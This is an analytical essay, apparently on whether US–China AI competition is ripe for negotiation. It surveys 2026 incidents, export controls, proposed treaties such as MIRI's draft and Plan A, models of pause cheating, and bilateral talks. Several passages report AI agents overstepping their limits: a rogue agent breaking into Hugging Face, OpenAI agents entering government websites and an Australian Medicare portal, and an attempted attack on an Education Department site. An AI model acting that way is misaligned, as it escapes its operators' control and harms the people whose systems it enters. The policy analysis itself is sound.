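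Chinese state media quickly turned the story into one about American AI. Hugging Face's staff had asked leading American models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because their safety rules could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company then used GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI). *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who concluded that global risks can be dealt with through openness but not through barriers to technology. The official news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had saved the day. Hugging Face's head of machine learning credited the model with helping to contain the attack quickly, but ChinaTalk concluded that the company had mostly used it to investigate afterwards.

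Other Chinese reactions were less partisan. On 29 August the newspaper of the Ministry of Science and Technology reported the incident prominently, in neutral, technical language. It asked how to stop many agents from making a danger worse by working together, but proposed no policy. A researcher at an institute under the industry ministry recommended using AI to defend against AI and treating every agent as a possible insider threat. A co-founder of Qihoo 360, one of China's largest security companies, said that an agent never tires, so it can fail ten thousand times and still get in. ChinaTalk judged that Beijing understood the danger but did not yet feel it was urgent.

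At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The next day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used American government websites in ways it had not expected. They had collected data from the Census Bureau and public information from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agents had reached non-public SEC information or changed anything on the SEC sites. Perspectives Med's *Contrôle de l’IA* adds that they got the census data with login details they had found online.

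Transluce, a research laboratory, separately found that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried a crude attack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attack failed, and the department said it had found no effect on the site or its databases. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, Transluce also found unexpected activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and five states, though it could not trace all of it to OpenAI. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had warned in August that this might happen.

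These incidents were alarming but did little damage, and most American officials had an obvious company to blame. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who co-chaired a House task force on AI, criticized how developers build AI, calling the models relentless and saying companies might have to retrain them from scratch. Some people did connect the danger to the pace of the race, including the heads of AI companies who had called for slower development that month. Representative Yassamin Ansari, another Democrat, later called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. None of them can commit the United States to an agreement, and the president, who can, had dismissed the calls for a slowdown.

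### People with no say

Much of the harm so far has fallen on people outside both governments, often in other countries. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health scheme, without permission. OpenAI told his government only on 10 September, and said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The Hong Kong operators exposed credentials from a system that Afghan citizens use to complain to their government.

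European governments complained instead that they could not test the model they were supposed to defend against. Plattner told the German parliament that her agency had to rely on countries with access to Mythos, such as Britain and the United States. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said Europe was not at the table. France's minister for AI responded by calling for a European system, which would add another competitor.

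These costs don't make the conflict riper until the leaders of the two rivals feel them. Foreigners have even less influence on Washington and Beijing than the war-weary Salvadoran public had on its army. They can complain, and an ally such as Australia may be listened to, but they cannot make either president feel the costs.

### When a foreseen catastrophe is enough

Zartman uses South Africa as his example of a foreseen catastrophe taking the place of present pain. When the white government and the African National Congress (ANC) began open talks in 1990, the government's police and army could put down any single uprising, and the ANC's guerrillas had never come close to defeating them. But repeated states of emergency had not restored lasting order after the revolt that began in the black townships in 1984. Sanctions and foreign banks' refusal to renew loans were also hurting the economy.

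Leaders on both sides in South Africa described the same danger. Nelson Mandela wrote to President P. W. Botha from prison in 1989 that he feared the country would split into hostile black and white camps slaughtering each other. F. W. de Klerk, who replaced Botha later that year, told parliament in February 1990 that without a negotiated understanding, violence would grow, and that this was in nobody's interest.

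Events kept the forecast believable after the talks began. The ANC broke off negotiations in June 1992 after a massacre in Boipatong township. That September, soldiers of the Ciskei homeland shot dead 28 people at an ANC march in Bisho, and within three weeks Mandela and de Klerk signed an agreement that restarted the talks. When a white extremist murdered the popular ANC leader Chris Hani in April 1993, many South Africans feared a civil war, and the negotiators set an election date within three months.

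Political violence killed about 14,000 people in South Africa between 1990 and 1994, so the case is less clear-cut than Zartman's description suggests. He is right that the casualties alone do not explain the talks, but they made the greater danger of civil war credible, because South Africans could imagine it as more of the violence they were already seeing.

The 2026 incidents do something similar for warnings about AI, on a much smaller scale. Officials in both countries also now describe some of the dangers in similar terms. In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has tested models for extreme risks, and that a co-founder of Anthropic called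 its results similar to his company's. Singer concludes that both sides are now concerned about such risks.

But a leader needs much more imagination to see how a break-in at a software company could lead to a disaster that threatens both countries. He has to accept a forecast about machines that do not exist yet, and Trump has said that AI's critics are worried about things that won't happen. South Africa's leaders also came to think that the conflict was producing the danger and that they needed their opponents' help to remove it. Xi talks about AI in roughly this way. Trump has suggested that winning would help the United States deal with the risks, which resembles the South African government's earlier view that crushing the ANC was the way to prevent a civil war.

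Accidental war comes closer to passing the South African test. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If both armies do this, each will leave less time for human judgement in order to keep up with the other. The competition creates this danger, so neither army can remove it alone. Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions addresses the danger, but neither government put it in a written statement. Liao added that there were still no concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

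Triolo describes a more deliberate route to war. Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were using those chips to get close to artificial general intelligence, fear of losing the race might lead them to act against the island when they otherwise would not. The danger is plausible, but it seems to worry analysts more than it worries either president, at least in public.

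### The gains that offset the pain

Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good". He acknowledged "some bad elements" that needed careful management, as Anews reported, and compared AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. He spoke after the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's disclosures about government websites, so he knew about them. A leader in a hurting stalemate would not normally describe its cause this way.

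Xi also promoted AI's economic benefits at the same summit, calling AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urging governments to use AI to upgrade their industries, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Both presidents treat AI as desirable, and they differ mostly over who should manage its dangers.

The gains are also easier to see than the dangers. Companies report sales and ministers open factories, but nobody sees the disasters that better precautions prevented. A leader could therefore fear the technology and still think competing is worthwhile. He might be more willing to limit automated weapons or hacking, which he would like the other side to give up too.

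### Export controls and the risk of hardening

American export controls are the only pain that a government is inflicting on purpose. Washington introduced the main restrictions in October 2022, covering advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and has since extended them to more products and companies. It still licenses some sales of the H200, but on 16 November 2026 it restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been able to rent abroad. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

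The controls have clearly encouraged China to replace American suppliers. Triolo described Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, and Chinese companies ordered few H200s even when they could get them. When American agencies in September accused Chinese developers of copying American models, China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from "high-level self-reliance", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*. But Chinese suppliers have not yet made up the loss, since the United States still has many times more AI computing power. Beijing had also made chips a target of its industrial policy by 2015, years before the first broad restrictions on AI chips, so the controls did not create its ambition to make its own.

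Some of China's behaviour looks like the hardening reaction. In June, after the Pentagon added Alibaba and BYD to a list of companies it says support the Chinese military, Beijing placed export controls on two American rare-earth companies. In September the commerce ministry called the copying accusations further evidence of American pursuit of "technological hegemony" and threatened countermeasures. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the same statement offered talks between the governments on an equal footing.

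Some evidence suggests that the controls push Beijing to negotiate. Singer writes that the Chinese officials who came to the first AI talks in Geneva in 2024 wanted to get export controls lifted. In November 2026, days after the new rules, Xi broke almost five decades of precedent by meeting Trump at the airport. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral" of controls and should hold back its restrictions on rare earths to protect the trade truce.

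In both cases, though, Beijing wanted to talk about the controls. The Americans had brought technical experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks. Washington rejected the idea of easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and Singer thinks it should reject it again. If China cannot get the controls eased by accepting limits on dangerous AI, the controls give it no reason to accept those limits. They instead give it a reason to make its own chips, which would end the pain without any agreement.

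A supporter of the controls could answer that they are meant to keep China behind, not to start negotiations. That policy is coherent, and a large enough American lead might eventually persuade Beijing that it could not win. But the policy would aim to defeat China rather than to create a stalemate that both sides feel.

### Which incidents both governments would feel

An incident is most likely to make the conflict riper if it hurts both countries and neither can plausibly blame the other. Both governments would also have to believe that they could not prevent a repeat by improving security at home. The 2026 incidents met none of these conditions. The comparison below, which applies the same reasoning to other cases, is an inference from the theory and the reactions so far. No government has set out its views in this form.

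| Incident | Likely target of blame | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| One company's agents break into a business in their own country | The company | Pressure for domestic rules |
| Hackers in one country use AI to attack the other | The rival government | Retaliation and better AI for defence |
| One country's agents shut down a hospital in the other by accident | The developer, and perhaps its government | Urgent contact if the developer's government admits the cause, a crisis if it does not |
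| Models from both countries escape control in similar ways within a short time | The technology and the haste of its developers | A shared sense of danger |
| Automated military systems bring the two forces close to fighting | Both armed forces | Pressure for limits on those systems |

The hospital example comes from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. The distinction matters for ripening because victims of a deliberate attack usually want to punish the attacker before they consider their own part in the rivalry. Officials might not know for days whether an incident was an accident or an attack.

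Whether an AI disaster led leaders to blame the competition would depend on its cause as well as its scale. If an American model caused a disaster that killed thousands of Americans, Beijing could treat it as proof that China's approach was safer, much as its media did after the Hugging Face incident. Washington might restrict the developer and urge its competitors to keep going. A smaller accident could do more to persuade both governments that the race was causing harm if investigators showed that developers in both countries had skipped the same safeguard to avoid falling behind. The governments would still have to accept those findings.

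Blame would also depend on how quickly each side disclosed an accident. OpenAI took until September to tell Australia, an American ally, about an intrusion in June. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's systems and Beijing heard nothing for that long, its officials would have good reason to suspect an attack. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September could shorten the delay. OpenAI and the outside investigators did at least publish their reports on the Hugging Face attack in both Chinese and English, so that Chinese officials could read for themselves that no human had ordered it.

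## Whether both sides see a way out

To see a way out, Washington and Beijing only have to believe that both of them want an agreement and could find one. On AI, that belief depends heavily on the kind of agreement, which could range from sending a message after an accident to allowing foreign inspectors inside American and Chinese data centres.

### What the two governments could agree

The least demanding step is for the two governments to tell each other about AI accidents, since this requires no inspectors and limits nobody's research. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for doing so. However, neither side can tell how many incidents the other has not reported.

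A promise to keep humans in control of weapons would depend more on trust, because no inspector could confirm what software runs inside the other side's command system. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi discussed other military decisions when they met in Shenzhen. The lack of inspection may not matter much for nuclear weapons, since a government that let a machine launch them would endanger itself. The promise is harder to trust for drones or air defence, where the side that acts faster may win.

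Shared testing would go further. The two countries could agree on tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, run them on their own models and exchange the results. But each government would also learn from the results how far ahead or behind it was, and either could leave its best model out of the tests.

Unlike these measures, limits on training would affect the race itself, and two groups have worked out in detail how such limits could operate.

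### The MIRI agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California drafted a treaty that would stop the most capable AI from advancing, possibly for decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). They think that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction.

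Their draft limits the computation used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers could not use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a new model, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They would need permission to use more than 10²² operations. Companies could keep using existing models, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

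The two governments would check compliance in four main steps.

1. Within 120 days, each country would put every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that it declares to a joint technical body. It would update the list at least every 90 days.
2. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to these facilities, to see whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.
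3. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would show the technical body its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing.
4. Both governments would go on using satellites and spies, and could inspect suspicious sites elsewhere.

The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a developer would need about 1.2 × 10²² operations to do what takes 10²⁴ today, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of chips. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

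Small hidden data centres are the draft's weak point. Intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, according to Scher and colleagues, but finding smaller ones requires help from the country's own authorities, which a government that meant to cheat would not give. Based on their figures for chip speed, a hidden site slightly below that size could exceed the legal limit within days. The draft relies on informants and surprise inspections to find these smaller sites.

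### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes that AI keep advancing at an agreed pace. Its plan, called Plan A, appears in a scenario that the group's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes the steps. The two governments would first take joint control of new chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. Auditors would check that the factories sold only to licensed customers. Investigators would then trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and the project estimates they could find 98.5 per cent. Finally, all the chips would go into licensed data centres, where both countries could monitor their use. The monitoring equipment would take one or two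 years to develop.

Both governments would then raise a shared limit on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause the increases at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040.

*a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* describes an earlier stage, in which the whole world stops training new models while negotiators spend a long time settling the remaining terms. This is like a ceasefire before a settlement. El Salvador's negotiators settled the terms before the ceasefire. A halt on AI training might remove the urgency that led the governments to negotiate, as an early ceasefire could have in El Salvador.

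Kokotajlo adds two safeguards in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Companies would publish how they train their models, though their customers' conversations would stay private. Each country would also make its new data centres easy for the other to destroy, either by giving the other a switch that disables the chips or by building them in a third country. American data centres might go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada.

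The second safeguard deals with a danger the agreement itself creates. During a long slowdown, the world's stock of computing power could grow ten or a hundred times larger, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume at a much higher speed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that this hardly matters to someone who thinks an unrestrained race is 99 per cent likely to end in extinction. For someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, an agreement that collapses could be far worse than no agreement.

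In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman replies that exposed data centres could tempt either side to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm. He adds that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own views. The objection is strong because the arrangement resembles the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe and shares many of its weaknesses.

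A critique also titled *AI 2040* objects that Plan A explains in detail how the governments would watch each other, but includes no procedures for making decisions. The governments would need to decide, for example, when to relax the limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified when it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed first period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. A leader who cannot see how the restrictions would end, or how to withdraw from them, may fear being locked into the agreement.

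Plan A's own authors put the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20 per cent.

### How long each side has to respond

Any limit on training has to deter secret cheating, and this may get harder as the agreement ages. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Several of the model's assumptions come from the AI Futures Project.

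In the model, the follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries. At first it gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader. This help fades as the gap closes, so a follower that secretly broke the pause would need twelve months to catch up instead of six. The leader has those twelve months, the response window, to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

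The window shrinks even if both countries obey the rules. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can work faster. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it began one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began two years in.

Gan then asks when a government would rather cheat. Each government values a successful secret advance at 3.2, mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1 and waiting while the other races at 0.6, which is the order of a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, an open race follows, so cheating yields either 3.2 or 1. When the chance of timely discovery is about 32 per cent, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. Inspectors therefore do not have to catch every cheat, but if they have less time to discover one, they must monitor more intensively to keep the chance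 at 32 per cent.

On Gan's assumptions, this monitoring costs each country

27 × 0.383 ÷ w

where w is the window in months. The cost is 0.86 at the start of the pause and 1.8 after two years. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, which is how much better mutual restraint is than a race. The cost reaches that limit when the window falls to 6.9 months, and this happens 18.9 months into the pause. The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

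| Assumption | Last month in which both would accept the agreement |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

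Gan chose these values for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. With the same values, a follower that overtook a paused leader would still be second to build AI that surpasses the best human experts, because the leader would restart with more computing power. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

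Gan also assumes that a cheat runs its full research programme, but under Plan A it would have only about 1.5 per cent of its chips in hiding. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the cheat would work at about 12 per cent of its normal speed. This would lengthen the catch-up time from about 16 months to 34 in the simplest version of Gan's formula, which leaves out growth in computing power. That calculation is an inference from the two sources, not one of Gan's results. If the governments also controlled every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow and the window would stop shrinking for this kind of cheating. It would still shrink for a government that openly seized its own monitored data centres.

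The model measures time from the start of a pause, but its results also suggest what could happen if the governments delayed an agreement. If China first matched American computing power while staying six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is a problem for ripeness theory because near-equality could help persuade both sides that neither can win, but would also make an agreement harder to police. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could start a pause even in this scenario. Whether delay makes a way out harder to find therefore depends on whether China gains computing power faster than monitoring improves.

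Greater fear does not always help an agreement either. In Gan's main scenario, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so a leading country that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than start racing. Its payoffs are ordered as in the game of chicken, which makes its threat to restart empty. Gan finds that the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and that the agreement then lasts until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 28 per cent, the two countries gain so little from restraint that the agreement lasts only a few days.

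### What inspection would expose

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness a country needs to prove its compliance can also threaten its security.

Their argument applies well to AI. An inspector confirming that a data centre was not training a forbidden model might also learn how the permitted models worked, what the armed forces used them for and where to aim a missile. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, so they would be reluctant to give Chinese inspectors the access to training code and data that the MIRI draft requires. In Gan's example, the pause becomes unacceptable from the start if the cost of monitoring rises by about three-quarters. A government worried about exposure could easily judge that it adds at least that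 much to the cost.

Engineers have several replies, the simplest of which is to control what inspectors take away. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would be supervised while they looked at code and data and could not remove any storage device, although they could still remember what they saw.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that both governments have checked and that can analyse confidential information without revealing it. In principle, each side could submit records of its training runs, and the other would learn only whether those runs broke the rules. If ordinary data centres also had special-purpose hardware, governments could verify limits on AI in them within a few years, provided they made a serious effort. A chip that securely reported its own use would also reduce the need for inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect this technology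 to take two to five years to develop, plus time to produce new chips or refit existing ones.

Plan A's more radical answer is to publish the research so that inspectors have less to steal. American companies would have to give away much of what Washington wants to protect. The locations of the data centres would also still be exposed, and Plan A intends the centres to be vulnerable.

The equipment itself looks affordable. 80,000 Hours estimates that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1–1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. But no two rivals have yet relied on such a system for something they considered vital.

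A breakthrough in AI methods could also defeat a deal. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 plan a* asked how a deal could survive if both governments learned of a method so efficient that they could run superintelligence on hidden chips. Neither government could check on the other, so the deal would hold only if each feared the technology enough to refrain from using it.

### Whether each side expects anything in return

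American officials have some reason to suspect that Beijing discusses safety as a way to raise the subject of chips, because the Chinese officials at the first AI talks in 2024 wanted export controls lifted. Chinese officials can as easily suspect that American talk of safety is meant to protect an American lead, since Anthropic has warned about its models and also lobbied for tighter export controls.

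The Chinese suspicion would be reasonable even if every American involved were sincere. In Gan's model, anything that slows the follower gives a paused leader more time. The follower's catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9 if it absorbs the leader's discoveries half as fast, and to 13.5 if its own research is a quarter slower. An American could therefore support export controls and protection against copying purely for safety, and these measures would still hold China back.

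The proposals also distribute the gains differently. A pause like the one in Gan's model would freeze the United States' lead. The MIRI draft would give both countries the same ceiling, and Scher and colleagues admit that this would give up the American lead. Plan A would let other countries catch up. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might accept because it is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The same reasoning gives Washington a motive to refuse, as long as it believes it can stay ahead.

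The tariff truce showed that these two governments can exchange equal concessions. Their agreements on AI so far have required neither to give up much, so they are weak evidence of how either would behave if restraint meant a larger sacrifice. Finke expects governments that believe more strongly in the danger to worry less about sovereignty and perfect verification. That is plausible, but Trump has not expressed such a belief.

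### Who could deliver compliance

In Zartman's theory, a valid spokesman must be able to deliver their side's compliance, which on AI means controlling private companies. Washington can do this, as Lutnick's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. Scher and colleagues note that Congress has bound industry to a treaty before, with a 1998 law requiring American companies to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A president acting alone would have weaker legal authority, as the Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs showed.

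Trump is an odd spokesman for limits on AI, because he has promised to block "globalist regulation" of it. The MIRI draft would let a Chinese inspector veto an American company's training run, which is probably close to what he meant by that phrase. Plan A fits his position better, since each government would regulate its own companies and the other would only verify compliance. He would still have to admit Chinese auditors.

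His successor might not keep the agreement either. Trump himself withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which Astral Codex Ten cites as a warning about how quickly such deals can end. In Plan A the two countries reach their agreement in 2029, and Trump's term ends that January, so Beijing would need confidence in a president it does not yet know.

Xi does not face elections and looks like the more reliable spokesman, but his control also has limits. In the October guidelines, Beijing had to threaten local officials to stop them rushing into new industries. If Beijing knew about the copying that American agencies allege, Washington has less reason to trust it. If Beijing did not know, Xi may be unable to deliver what he promises. Neither government can recall a model once a company has published its weights.

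Both governments would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the treaty that requires them. Beijing has tolerated that arrangement for decades, but Taiwan's chip factories matter far more to both governments than its reactors do.

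### The central coalition in each capital

Pruitt uses "central coalition" to mean the people on both sides who are ready to negotiate. For modest measures, this coalition looks quite broad. It includes Xi and even Bessent, who presented the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions. Officials can support these measures and still want to win the AI race.

The coalition for limits on training is much narrower. Its American members include a few Democrats in Congress and some company heads who want slower development. Trump, Bessent and Speaker Johnson are outside it, as are the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Semafor reported the accelerationists' criticism of Plan A. In China, researchers who test models for extreme risks would be natural members. The state security minister, who fears both advanced AI and American control of technology, could support either an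 agreement or a faster Chinese programme.

AI companies left outside the coalition could wreck an agreement by continuing to train models, much as an armed faction can by continuing to fight. The coalition would therefore have to include most of the leading developers, not just a few worried executives, or include governments willing to force the rest to comply.

### What might attract both sides

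A lasting agreement needs a mutually enticing opportunity as well as relief from danger. Gan's pause offers little such opportunity. Of the 1.5 that each country gains, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from spending less on development, and both are avoided losses. If one country came to think the danger was exaggerated, it would lose most of its reason to stay.

Plan A promises far more. It describes a future with economies that double every year, cures for diseases and AI systems available to everyone. But for these gains to be a reason to sign, a government that expects AI to make it rich anyway has to believe that the agreement would add to them, or at least help it survive to enjoy them. Trump and Xi already talk about AI's economic benefits without suggesting that either country needs the other to get them.

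American help with cyber defence might be more attractive in the near term. Chinese companies could use a model like Mythos to repair software that American companies also rely on. But attackers can use the same model to find flaws to exploit, so Washington would be giving Beijing the ability it most wants to withhold.

Beijing has asked most clearly for access to chips, which Washington has refused to trade for safety commitments. Access may also be losing its value to Beijing as China builds up its own chip industry. In Gan's model, giving China more computing power would also reduce the time it needs to catch up, and the agreement would need more monitoring. To address this, Plan A suggests that the United States could supply chips only to data centres that both countries inspect, so that China would gain computing power by accepting the checks. Neither government has proposed this, and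 it would appeal to Beijing only if Beijing trusted Washington not to cut off the supply later.

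## What the US–China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026 show

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since May 2024, although neither government seems to have given up hope of winning the AI race. If ripeness is necessary for serious negotiations, either these talks are not serious or the two governments already feel a stalemate over a narrower issue. The theory may also be wrong about agreements this small.

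### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments' experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office and four agencies that deal with science, planning, the internet and industry. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" but listed no commitments. The Americans also complained about misuse of AI, including by China.

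According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk, while Beijing treated the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations, as it had treated earlier climate talks. Beijing's choice of delegates supports this account, since the foreign ministry's department for North America led the delegation instead of its arms control department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

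In August 2024 Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing. China promised a second round of talks on AI in its press release, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round had not taken place when Trump returned to office, and the channel lapsed.

Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence, in Lima in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that this took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would separate China from Russia. The sentence did not set up inspections or limit research.

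### Beijing, May 2026

The incoming Trump administration had little interest in continuing the dialogue. Its attitude changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. Alarm in both capitals led officials to explore an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that Trump and Xi agreed at the summit that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Beijing announced this as a formal result. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Washington was not keeping the talks secret, since Bessent discussed them on television that month, but Beijing seems to have been keener to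 present them as an achievement.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. The Chinese state report, carried in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end of an account of trade consultations.

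Xi visited the White House four days later. Late on 25 September, the administration published the results in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). There were two commitments on AI:

- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November;
- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

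Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for warning each other. He thought an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger.

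### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations shortly before he left for Asia. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted them to share ways of keeping human judgement in command and to set up a direct channel for prompt warnings.

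Bessent planned to discuss these subjects with He Lifeng in Shenzhen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Just before he left, the Commerce Department issued the new restrictions on chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written them, so Bessent was responsible for part of the pressure on China while also leading the talks.

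It is unclear whether the dialogue session due by November took place. Bessent later mentioned a conversation with Chinese officials, but neither government appears to have announced a formal session or published any testing standards. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Two days later, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides expected to settle the details in the coming days.

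The main news came from the meeting between Trump and Xi on 19 November. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* summarises the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer communication to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this understanding.

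The lack of a text matters because Bessent described the understanding in two ways. The Straits Times reported that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the broader version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. The Lima sentence covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments had agreed on its wording.

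Trump and Xi put another security principle in writing that day, declaring with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). They may have left military AI out because they had not agreed on details, or Bessent may have made a loose conversation sound firmer than it was.

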